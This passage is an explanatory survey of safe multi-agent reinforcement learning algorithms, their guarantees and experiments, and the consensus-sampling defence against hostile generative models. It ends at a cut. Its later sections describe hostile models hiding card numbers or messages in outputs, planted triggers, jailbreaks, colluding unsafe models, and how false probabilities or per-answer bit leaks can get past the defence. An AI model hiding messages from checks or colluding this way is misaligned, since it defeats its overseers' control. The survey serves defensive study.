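The neural-network versions drop several of the theorem's premises. Computing the largest divergence would mean checking every state, so MACPO limits the average divergence over sampled states. It also replaces the reward and the costs with linear approximations, and the divergence with a quadratic one. These approximations can produce a policy that exceeds its cost limit, and the agent then takes a recovery step that aims only to lower the cost. The algorithm may also start from an unsafe joint policy, as it did in the experiments.

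MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler. It adds the costs to the objective with multipliers and ignores any further gain once an action's probability moves outside a set range around its old value. In the experiments, each update had five small steps, which Gu and colleagues say may be too few to satisfy the constraints early in training.

Both algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, were tested on two suites of simulated tasks built for the purpose, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. In the first, each agent controls some of the joints of a robot that has to run without hitting obstacles. In the second, agents control parts of robot arms that put a peg into a hole. Both algorithms soon brought the safety costs to zero or nearly zero, while three unconstrained methods often exceeded the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, but on every task at least one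 unconstrained method did as well or better.

These tasks don't quite fit the model. In the tasks with an ant-like robot, the cost is 1 when the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. Because several agents move the same body, this cost depends on what all of them do.

### Why multipliers misbehave at a limit of zero

After each round, a multiplier method adjusts $\lambda$ in proportion to the gap between the measured cost $C_k$ and the limit $d$:

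$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $d = 1$ and the cost is 3 in one round and 0.5 in the next. The multiplier rises by $2\eta$, then falls by $0.5\eta$. With $d = 0$, it rises by $3\eta$ and then by another $0.5\eta$. The gradient on the multiplier is never negative, so the multiplier can only grow.

The penalty's effect on the policy grows with its weight, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost has as much influence as one unit of reward.

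Zhang and colleagues found that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier at a rate of only $10^{-7}$, so the multiplier is in effect a fixed penalty set by the designer, and its starting value largely determines the result. They tested starting values of 1 and 5 on tasks where three agents had to reach or cover positions without colliding. A value of 1 generally led to frequent violations. A value of 5 made the agents safer but much worse at the task, and in a narrow corridor they ignored their goals entirely. Raising the rate to 0.003 let the multiplier adjust but made training less stable.

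A positive cost limit avoids the multiplier's one-way growth, but agents can still exceed the limit during training. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two agents control an ant-like robot with a speed limit. Their average cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then rose as they used the slack under the cost limit to earn more reward. It exceeded that limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, then fell again. Even if the multiplier settles, independent agents may not reach their best feasible policy, because strong duality can fail.

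### Replacing the multiplier with a budget

Zhang and colleagues designed Def-MARL for problems that allow no violations. It replaces the multiplier with a budget $z$ for the total task cost, which might combine distance from the goals and energy use. Write $J(\pi)$ for the task cost of a joint policy and $G(\pi)$ for the worst violation by any agent at any step, which is positive if anyone enters the unsafe set. The method looks for

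$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{G(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\} \le 0.$$

The inner problem is to find the best joint policy for a given budget $z$ on the task cost $J(\pi)$. If $z is large, $J(\pi) - z$ is far below zero and training only reduces violations. If $z$ is small, training reduces the task cost instead. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget for which a joint policy can be both safe and within budget. Because the method subtracts $z$ rather than multiplying by it, a large $z$ does not enlarge the training updates.

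During training, the algorithm draws budgets at random and gives them to the policies as an input. The budget shrinks as the agents use it, so a group that starts with 10 and uses 2 in one step has 8 left. The agents therefore learn to act under every budget and can choose one after deployment.

The agents choose the budget without a central computer. Each agent $i$ uses a learned safety estimate to find $z_i$, the smallest budget at which it expects no violation of its own. By the theorem, the correct budget for the group is the largest $z_i$. If three drones arrive at 4, 6 and 9, they should all use 9. Agreeing on this maximum is a small consensus problem. In theory, any budget above the correct one is also safe, so an agent that exaggerates its $z_i$ makes the group less efficient but not less safe.

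The proof needs one more premise, that an agent that is safe at one budget remains safe at every larger one. Suppose two drones have three possible routes:

- a route that costs 10 but brings drone 2 too close to a wall, with a violation of 5
- a route that costs 12 but brings drone 1 too close to another wall, with a violation of 1
- a route that costs 20 and is safe for both.

The inner problem selects the route with the lowest task cost for budgets below 7, the middle route for budgets between 7 and 19, and the safe route for budgets above 19. Drone 1 is safe on the lowest-cost route, so it requests the lowest possible budget, while drone 2 requests about 7. The drones use the larger budget, which selects the middle route and endangers drone 1. The theorem assumes that different budgets lead to different task costs, but a continuous range of routes can satisfy that assumption and still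 follow this pattern. The agents recompute their budgets at every step, so drone 1 may request a larger budget in time to stay safe, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### How Def-MARL performed

In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues skipped the agreement step and let each agent use its own $z_i$. They compared both versions on six tasks with three agents. Between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of agents stayed safe from start to finish without agreement, and between 96.9 and 99.0 per cent did with it. With three training runs and 32 starting positions, each rate covers 288 agents, so the largest difference is about three agents. Agreement therefore made no large difference in these tasks, but the test was too small to detect a rare failure.

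Def-MARL was also tested on three real miniature drones, which had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals from 16 different starting positions. It succeeded every time. A decentralised predictive controller, in which each drone had an assigned goal and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity, succeeded in 62.5 per cent of trials. A central predictive controller without assigned goals never succeeded, because it sent only the nearest drone towards the goals. Its success rate rose to 87.5 per cent when the researchers assigned a goal to each drone.

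Def-MARL succeeded in all sixteen trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Seven drones also succeeded from all nine starts in the same space. The trials did not include any other learned policies, so they cannot show that Def-MARL is better than MAPPO-Lagrangian on real drones.

Errors in the learned safety estimate matter more than the lack of agreement. To allow for these errors, the method can require a margin $\xi$, so that an agent accepts a budget only if the predicted worst value of its violation measure is at most $-\xi$. This measure jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the edge of the unsafe set. On a task where three agents had to spread out along a line, the safety rate depended strongly on $\xi$.

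| Margin $\xi$ | Agents that stayed safe | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The full margin raised the task cost by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues used 0.4 in their main experiments. They acknowledge that the safety guarantee assumes an optimal policy and an exact safety estimate, and that their framework leaves out noise and communication delays.

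They trained a policy with eight agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. With 512, 99.5 per cent of agents stayed safe, so an average of about 2.6 became unsafe in each run. If agents failed independently, 92 per cent of runs would include at least one failure. If all failures were separate collisions between two agents, about 72 per cent would. The standard run in these environments lasts 128 steps of 0.03 seconds, or just under four seconds.

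### Dividing responsibility for a shared violation

Another problem with a shared constraint is that a penalty for the whole team does not show which agent should change. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load past an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck.

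SafeDiSTL starts from a rule about the whole run, such as "the load never touches an obstacle", written in a formal language that also measures how badly a run breaks it. It adds a cost only when the violation exceeds the worst so far, and the cost equals the increase. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 2, then 5, then 3 centimetres, the costs are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst violation, 5. It does not discount costs, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

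The algorithm then calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the result and divides the cost among the robots in proportion. This requires a differentiable model of the motion. If the robots' effects on the second cost are in the ratio 6:3:1, they receive penalties of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. The calculation uses the size of each effect but not its direction, so a robot that pushed the load away from the obstacle may receive as large a penalty as one that pushed it towards the obstacle.

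Zheng and colleagues tested the method with three robots that push a package to a goal. With one obstacle in the way, the results were as follows.

| Method | Package reached the goal | No contact with the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

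SafeDiSTL was four times as likely to deliver the package safely as the next best method, which had no constraint. MACPO did worse than the unconstrained method on both measures, although its costs had been near zero in the 2021 tests. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate of safe delivery fell to 3.5 per cent, and it avoided contact slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The method did better in a simulated road network, where six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared centre. All three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as the unconstrained method, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 43 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Limiting average overcrowding is also reasonable, since a few extra vehicles cause only delay.

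Guo and colleagues instead removed safety from the learning problem by having a fixed controller enforce the constraints. The learned planner can therefore use an ordinary unconstrained algorithm, and its environment is stable because the controller does not change during training. The agents stayed safe from the beginning of training, when the learned baselines, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, still caused violations. But the controller is less suitable for tasks with physical contact, such as pushing a package, the kind SafeDiSTL attempts.

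### What the benchmarks count

Results from different studies are hard to compare because they use different safety measures. Gu and colleagues report average cost, Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues report the share of agents that stay safe, and Zheng and colleagues report the share of runs without any violation. Only the last measure directly estimates the probability that a group avoids catastrophe. A useful test would report it with the number of agents, the length of a run and the number of runs.

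It also matters whether the agents completed their task. In a navigation test by Zheng and colleagues, four agents had to stay in radio contact on the way to a shared destination. Agents trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian kept contact throughout in 57 per cent of runs and those trained with SafeDiSTL in 55 per cent, but the SafeDiSTL agents reached the destination safely more often, in 44 per cent of runs.

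Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks. *OmniPiano* (2026), for example, has piano-playing tasks for several branches of reinforcement learning, including safe and multi-agent learning. Its safety tests check whether a policy can play the music while respecting physical limits throughout a long performance.

### When someone tampers with the observations

Ordinary benchmarks also give agents observations that no one has tampered with. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested attacks that slightly alter what some agents observe after training. They attacked four algorithms, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in simulations of walking robots, robot hands and road traffic. Carefully chosen changes raised the safety cost substantially, while the reward stayed about the same or increased.

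In one robot-hand task with six agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian normally had a safety cost of zero and a reward of 619. When an attacker altered three agents' observations, the cost rose to 21, but the reward also rose, to 627, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. Random observation errors of the same size left the cost at zero, so a test with ordinary sensor noise would not have revealed the weakness.

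Like the drones with the shared faulty altimeter, the affected agents follow their policies correctly but act on false data. Unlike Byzantine consensus protocols, the training methods here don't specify how many faulty agents the group can tolerate, and their cost limits apply only when agents receive their normal observations.

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the agents' policies and critics, so this is close to a worst case. They suggest comparing the safety cost that the critic predicts with the actual cost, and raising an alarm when the cost climbs while the reward looks normal. This could reveal a gradual rise in minor violations, but it would come too late if the first violation were a catastrophe. A shield could block the dangerous action if it used its own sensors instead of the altered observations. Agents could also be trained on altered observations from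 the start. This has made single agents more robust, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it against coordinated changes to several agents' observations.

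## Learning over a network by agreeing on parameters and penalties

Constrained training often relies on a central program that receives every agent's reward and cost. Companies whose fleets share roads may not want to hand over this data, and a large network may have no machine that can collect it. Without a central trainer, each agent receives only its own reward and cost, and learns partly through averaging consensus on numbers it exchanges with its neighbours. The averaging works as it did for the three robots on the track, but the numbers are now parameters, the adjustable values inside a learned function.

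The agents can average value estimates, policy parameters or multipliers. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) analyses a method that averages value estimates. Each agent learns to predict the team's future reward, corrects the prediction with its own private reward, and averages the prediction's parameters with its neighbours. It keeps its own policy and uses the shared prediction to improve it. Agents can also agree on a figure for the group's total cost, as Def-MARL's drones do when they adopt the largest requested budget.

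Agents that disagree about a value estimate pursue slightly different goals. Disagreement about a policy or a multiplier can be more dangerous, because an agent may then plan around actions that the others will not take.

### One round of Safe Dec-PG

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm called Safe Dec-PG for agents that each have their own safety limit. An agent's cost may depend on everyone's actions. All agents observe the full state and all actions, but rewards and costs stay private. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted reward, $C_i$ its expected discounted cost and $d_i$ the limit, its penalised objective is

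$$f_i(\theta,\lambda_i) = -R_i(\theta) + \lambda_i\,\bigl(C_i(\theta)-d_i\bigr),$$

and the team tries to make the average of these as small as possible. Agent $i$ stores a copy $\theta_i$ of all the agents' policy parameters, a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for its own limit, and a tracker $y_i$, which estimates the team's average gradient. In round $k$ it does three things.

First, it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies and takes a step against the tracker:

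$$\theta_i(k+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\theta_j(k) - \beta_k\, y_i(k).$$

Suppose two agents with equal weights hold 2 and 4 for some parameter, so the average is 3. If agent 1's tracker is 1 and the step size $\beta_k$ is 0.1, agent 1's new parameter value is $3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 2.9$.

Next, it acts with the others for several sampled runs, computes the gradient $g_i$ of its own objective, and updates the tracker:

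$$y_i(k+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j(k) + g_i(k+1) - g_i(k).$$

An agent can compute only its own gradient, which may favour itself at the others' expense. Adding each change in the gradient and averaging keeps the mean of all trackers equal to the mean of all current gradients. (The formula as printed uses the same multiplier for both gradients and starts the trackers at zero. With exact gradients and identical starting copies, the difference would then always be zero and no policy would ever change. Subtracting the gradient from the previous round, as above, with $g_i(0)=0$, avoids this.)

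Finally, the agent adjusts its multiplier by the usual rule, with one extra factor:

$$\lambda_i(k+1) = \max\bigl\{0,\ (1-\rho\tau_k)\,\lambda_i(k) + \rho\,(C_i-d_i)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the step size, and $\tau_k$ is a small factor that decreases over time. This factor pulls the multiplier towards zero, which steadies the process enough for the convergence proof.

### What Safe Dec-PG converges to

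Lu and colleagues measure progress by a gap with three parts: the size of the team's average gradient, how far the multipliers are from settling, and how far the copies are from their mean. They prove that the expected squared gap at a round picked at random from $N$ rounds is of order $\log N/\sqrt N$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds. The number of sampled runs per round must also grow like $\sqrt N$, so each round needs 4 times as many runs and the total grows 64-fold.

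The proof requires a connected network with doubly stochastic weights, bounded rewards and costs, smooth objectives, and a joint policy strictly within all the limits. The end point is stationary, meaning that no small change improves the penalised objective, but it may be far from the best policy or even infeasible. The proof caps the multipliers, and a multiplier at its cap counts as settled even if the agent is still over its limit.

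In the main test, five agents had to reach their own landmarks without coming too close to each other. Lu and colleagues compared Safe Dec-PG only with a method that had no constraints. Safe Dec-PG scored much higher on safety and about the same on the task. But the safety scores are averages over the network, so they do not show whether every agent met its own limit.

### Agents that see only part of the network

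In a large network, agents cannot all observe the full state. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, let each agent use only the states and actions of agents within a few links. They assume that agents' influence on each other falls exponentially with distance. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, object that this method needs every agent's multipliers, which could reveal private information. Their algorithm, DSPD, uses one network to share states, actions and rewards over short distances and another to share policy parameters and multipliers.

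The policies are coupled, so each agent's choice depends on the states and policy parameters of all agents within $\kappa_p$ links. Each agent sends its true parameters and multiplier only to direct neighbours, and everyone else has to estimate them. If one of 25 agents raises its multiplier by 0.1, it and its direct neighbours add a total of 2.5 to their running estimates, so the average over all 25 rises by exactly 0.1. Repeated averaging then spreads the change. Dai and colleagues prove that the estimation errors shrink like $1/m$ for multipliers and $1/\sqrt m$ for policy parameters, where $m$ is the number of rounds. Every agent eventually has accurate estimates of everyone's values, so privacy is limited.

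Ignoring distant agents causes an error in the policy gradient of at most

$$\frac{2(R_f+\lambda_{\max}R_g)\,BN}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\gamma^{\lceil(\kappa+1)/\kappa_p\rceil}.$$

Here $R_f$ and $R_g$ bound the rewards and costs, $\lambda_{\max}$ caps the multipliers, $B$ bounds the policies' sensitivity to their parameters, and $N$ is the number of agents. Each agent uses rewards from up to $\kappa+2\kappa_p$ links away. Influences from farther away take several steps to arrive, so discounting reduces them. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa=\kappa_p=1$, as in the experiment, the last factor is 0.81, so the bound is only slightly smaller than if $\kappa$ were zero. Reducing the factor to 0.01 would require $\kappa = 43$.

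The convergence theorem assumes that the second network repeatedly connects all the agents and that the policies keep exploring every state and action. It guarantees, with high probability, a round in which the policy is nearly stationary, apart from the error caused by ignoring distant agents. Dai and colleagues point out that this does not show the limits are met. Part of the problem is that the theorem's step sizes for the multipliers shrink like $1/(2m)$. If an agent in a network of 25 constantly exceeds its limit by one unit, its multiplier reaches only about 0.3 after a million rounds.

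In their experiment, 25 transmitters on a five-by-five grid shared 16 access points. If two transmitters sent to the same point at once, both transmissions failed, and each transmitter had a limit on its discounted number of transmissions. Over 16 training runs per method, DSPD delivered more packets than either MAPPO-Lagrangian or the method of Ying and colleagues. All three methods started over the limit, and DSPD got below it first and by the largest margin, though the transmission counts are again averages over agents. The test is also weak evidence about larger networks, because the nine transmitters in the middle of the grid used rewards from all 25, and even those in the corners used rewards from 16.

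### When copies of a multiplier differ

Suppose two pumps share a power supply that fails above 10 kilowatts. Each pump's controller has its own copy of the multiplier $\lambda$ on power. The controller scores each joint action as the water delivered minus $\lambda$ times the power used, picks the joint action with the highest score, and carries out its own part.

| Joint action | Water | Power | Score at $\lambda=0.9$ | Score at $\lambda=1.3$ |
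|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 only | 12 | 9 kW | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Pump 2 only | 9 | 6 kW | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Both | 13 | 15 kW | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 kW | 0 | 0 |

If controller 1 holds 0.9 and controller 2 holds 1.3, each plans for its own pump to run alone and switches it on. Each plan meets the limit, but together the pumps draw 15 kilowatts and the supply fails.

If the controllers update their multipliers from their own plans, both lower them, since the planned power use of 9 and 6 is below the limit of 10 in each case. If they measure the actual power, both raise them, but only after the supply has failed. Averaging the multipliers first would give both controllers 1.1, and both would then choose pump 2 alone. But close agreement may not be enough, because controllers with multipliers of 0.99 and 1.01 would still switch on both pumps between them. It is safer for the controllers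 to agree on the joint action itself and keep the pumps off until they have.

In Safe Dec-PG, only one agent holds the multiplier for each limit, so agents can't have conflicting copies of it, but their copies of the policies can still differ, with the same effect. DSPD's multiplier estimates eventually become accurate, but this does not prevent harm in the early rounds. Both algorithms usually adjust smooth policies in small steps, so a small disagreement matters less than it does for pumps that are either on or off.

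### Whether agreement makes agents alike

Gu and colleagues, who developed MACPO, object that consensus makes neighbouring agents share parameters, which can lead to worse policies. This risk is real if all agents must follow the same policy. At the junction, for example, two cars that follow the same policy and see the same situation cannot reliably carry out "car 1 goes, car 2 waits".

The objection does not apply to Safe Dec-PG as Lu and colleagues define it. Each copy contains a separate set of parameters for every agent, so the cars can agree on the list "go, wait" and each follow its own entry. The objection would apply if an implementation gave all agents one common set, unless the policy also took the agent's identity or position as an input. It also does not apply to agents that average only value estimates and keep their own policies. In DSPD's experiment, neighbours' parameters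 had a weight of only 10 per cent in each agent's policy.

However, keeping separate entries requires a lot of communication. In the test with five agents, each policy network had about 1,000 parameters, so an agent would have to send each neighbour about 10,000 numbers in every round, 5,000 for a full copy of the parameters and 5,000 for the tracker.

### How one agent can steer the others

An agent that stops averaging can control what the others learn, just as the robot that stayed at the 0 metre mark drew the other two towards it. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta studied an agent that learns only from its own reward, ignores its neighbours' parameters and keeps sending out its own. They prove that every agent's value estimates converge to those for this agent's reward. The other agents then adjust their policies to increase its reward, although by their own estimates they are helping the team.

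In a test with five agents on a six-by-six grid, all five learned to reach their targets when they were all honest. With one adversary, only the adversary had reached its target in the final state the researchers show.

The study does not include safety limits, but its result for a fixed policy holds for any bounded signal, including a cost. If agents estimated the group's average cost in the same way, an agent that had no costs of its own and ignored its neighbours would drive the others' estimates to zero. Their multipliers would fall, and the penalties would stop discouraging dangerous actions.

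### What resilient averaging restores

An agent can trim extreme values before averaging, but if it trims each parameter separately, an attacker can still push many parameters to the edge of the accepted range, and these small shifts can add up to a large error. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) therefore have each agent reduce a neighbour's message to one number, the correction it implies for the current prediction. The agent trims up to $H$ corrections from each end before averaging, so the required number of honest agents does not grow with the number of parameters.

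The theorem assumes at most $H$ Byzantine agents, whose policies eventually stop changing, and a $(2H+1)$-robust network. A fully connected network needs at least $4H+1$ agents to meet this condition. Under these assumptions, the honest agents agree on their value estimates, and their policies end up near a local optimum. The distance from that optimum depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If the rewards are identical, false messages leave no lasting error in the value estimates. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2020 paper on trimmed averaging, also finds that the remaining error depends on differences in rewards and on the network.

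Figura, Lin and colleagues tested the method on a similar grid against a greedy agent, a faulty one that sent constant values, and one that tried to minimise the others' rewards. The honest agents did badly in all three cases without trimming, but learned nearly optimal policies with trimming at $H=1$. Trimming only filters messages, so it can't stop a hostile agent from driving into the others.

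The remaining error cannot be removed in general. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that agents cannot always compute the exact value for the honest agents' average reward if some agents may be Byzantine. With up to $f$ Byzantine agents, no algorithm can guarantee that fewer than $f$ honest agents are ignored. This is a serious problem for safety because an ignored agent may be the only one that has detected a danger. Suppose five honest agents allow for one Byzantine agent, and one of the five reports a cost of 10 while the other four report 0. They discard the 10 as an extreme value and settle on 0, although the true average is 2. Safe Dec-PG lets each agent enforce its own limit, so the warning is at least not lost through averaging.

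Exact results are possible against a weaker attacker. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) assumes that every agent is honest but an attacker can alter or block up to $F$ transmissions at each step. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on, so the same message reaches a receiver by several routes. The receiver accepts it only if enough copies are identical. Four fully connected agents can withstand one corrupted transmission per step, because each message arrives by three routes and at least two copies match.

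In other networks, any two agents must have either many such routes between them or very few, so that both accept each other's messages or neither does. A computer can check this condition quickly, unlike robustness. With trimming, one agent may accept another's message while the other rejects its message, which biases the average. For value functions that are linear in their parameters, Lee and Panagou prove that the agents reach the same limits as they would without an attack. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) had already proved a similar result for agents that store a separate value for each state and action.

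Both results depend on the agents' honesty. If an agent sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours, the copies match and the check accepts them.

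## Abstaining or asking for help when danger cannot be recognised

Shields, barrier functions and cost limits need someone to specify or at least measure what is unsafe. Nobody can do this for some dangers, such as a security hole planted in a long program or a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that even a superintelligent inspector cannot reliably detect some of these dangers by examining the output alone.

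An alternative is to compare the probabilities that several models give an output, without judging the output itself. For example, if one model hides a credit card number in a picture of a horse, it gives that exact picture a far higher probability than ordinary models do.

### How consensus sampling works

Suppose there are $k$ models, and at least $s$ of them are safe, though nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output $y$ from it, and computes the probability that every model gives to $y$. Write these in increasing order as $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$. The algorithm accepts $y$ with probability

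$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)},$$

which compares the $s$ models least likely to produce $y$ with the whole group. If it rejects $R$ outputs in a row, it abstains.

With three models and $s = 2$, an output to which the models assign probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. If a hostile model assigns a dangerous output a probability of 0.5 and the other two assign it one in a million, the chance of acceptance is about six in a million.

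Call the probability that a model produces an unsafe output its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The chance that a given round returns $y$ is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, and the group average cancels:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)\times\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)} = \frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

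For any output, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than those of the $s$ safest models. Summing over all unsafe outputs therefore shows that the algorithm's risk is at most the average risk of those models in one round, and at most $R$ times that over $R$ rounds. If the safe models have a risk of one in a million and $R = 10$, the algorithm's risk is at most one in 100,000. The proof doesn't depend on which outputs are unsafe, so the bound also covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

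Let $Z$ be the chance that a single round returns an answer. $Z$ is the sum of the last expression over all outputs. The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. For $R = 10$, this is about 0.1 per cent if $Z = 0.5$ and 90 per cent if $Z = 0.01$.

If a user reruns the algorithm after every abstention, the number of rounds is no longer capped, and the risk is at most $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safest models. With $Z = 0.01$ and an average risk of one in a million, that is one in 10,000. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee a smaller multiple. When rounds are capped, no rule can guarantee a smaller multiple than the algorithm does without abstaining more often.

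### What the guarantee needs

The algorithm must know the true probabilities. Suppose it receives a false probability of one in a million for the hostile model's dangerous output, the same probability that the other two models give that output. The ratio is then 1, and the algorithm accepts the dangerous output whenever it is drawn, which could be in a third of first rounds. A trusted program therefore has to run the models and compute the probabilities itself rather than rely on figures from a remote agent. If several agents each ran the algorithm, they would draw different outputs and still need a consensus protocol to settle on one.

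At least $s$ models must also be safe on the given prompt. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

The bound applies to one prompt at a time. Hostile models can hide at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a message in each answer, or about 3.5 bits for $R = 10$. After 20 answers, the bound no longer rules out the leak of a 67-bit card number.

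Overlap is the hardest requirement to meet. It is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, which is 35 per cent for $R = 10$. This result holds only if a majority of the models are safe. With $s = 1$, a hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain by giving zero probability to every output the other models produce.

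Even safe models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two safe models agree perfectly except that each word has a 10 per cent chance of being one that the other model would never use. After 100 words, their overlap is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. If a hostile third model shares no outputs with them, $R$ must be about 75,000 for a 63 per cent chance of an answer. The risk bound then rises from one in a million to 7.5 per cent.

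Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. Large models could write short hints for a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the algorithm could sample from the small model's answers. Developers could also train different models towards the same distribution. These measures are less necessary when outputs are short and tightly specified, and for a yes-or-no decision overlap is the same as agreement. The method therefore suits a choice between a few joint actions at a junction better than a long written plan.

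Safe models can agree on a mistake even when the answers are short. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models that answered unanimously were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a mathematics test but only 77 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because they shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) therefore bases abstention on how a group of medical models came to agree. Its method checks whether the models' reasons support one another and presents the models with counter-evidence. The counter-evidence overturned between 14 and 26.5 per cent of wrong unanimous answers, but only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of correct ones. Most of the wrong answers remained, so the method has to abstain on further cases to keep the error rate among its answers within a set limit.

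### What the experiments tested

Kalai and colleagues first tested consensus sampling on 64-bit strings. One safe source chose each bit with a fair coin, another had a slight bias, and a hostile source fixed some of the bits to encode a secret. The safe sources produced a one-bit secret about half the time by chance, so the algorithm had little basis for rejecting it. A fair source produces a given 16-bit secret in only one of every 65,536 strings on average, and the algorithm suppressed longer secrets much more strongly.

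In the second test, an image model drew pictures for 30 prompts. Two sources used the model normally, and the third hid a card number in each picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with $R = 1$, 23 per cent with $R = 2$, 10 per cent with $R = 3$ and none with $R = 4$. With only 30 prompts, the true rate at which the algorithm returns unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 per cent.

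Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave its own picture a probability of 1. $Z$ was therefore 0.5, which predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, roughly what the test found. The test confirms the arithmetic but does not show how often independently trained models would abstain.

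### Always giving an answer

A variant from December 2025, described in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it goes back to the rejected outputs and keeps up to $s$ of those with the highest chances of acceptance. From these, it returns the one with the largest total probability among the $k-s$ models that favour it most. If the safe models have an average risk of $\varepsilon$ and this last step returns an unsafe output with probability $\rho$, the total risk is at most

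$$R\varepsilon + (1-Z)^R\rho.$$

The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. But with $Z = 0.01$ and $R = 10$, that term is still $0.9\rho$, and raising $R$ increases the first term.

The last step can also favour a hostile model. Suppose there are three models, $s = 2$ and $R = 2$, and the hostile model gives one dangerous output a probability of 1. If the algorithm draws this output and a less certain one and rejects both, it still keeps them and then returns the dangerous one.

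The paper reports a fivefold improvement in its "safe rate", the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model. This measure counts every abstention as a failure, and subtracting the abstentions changes the result.

| Simulated setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
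| Unsafe minority | Variant | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Variant | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models, but it also returned so many more answers in total that a smaller share came from unsafe models. That share was 17 per cent compared with 28 in the first setting, and 32 compared with 91 in the second. The variant is the better choice if having no answer is more dangerous than having one from its last step, but not if abstaining is harmless.

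### Asking a mentor

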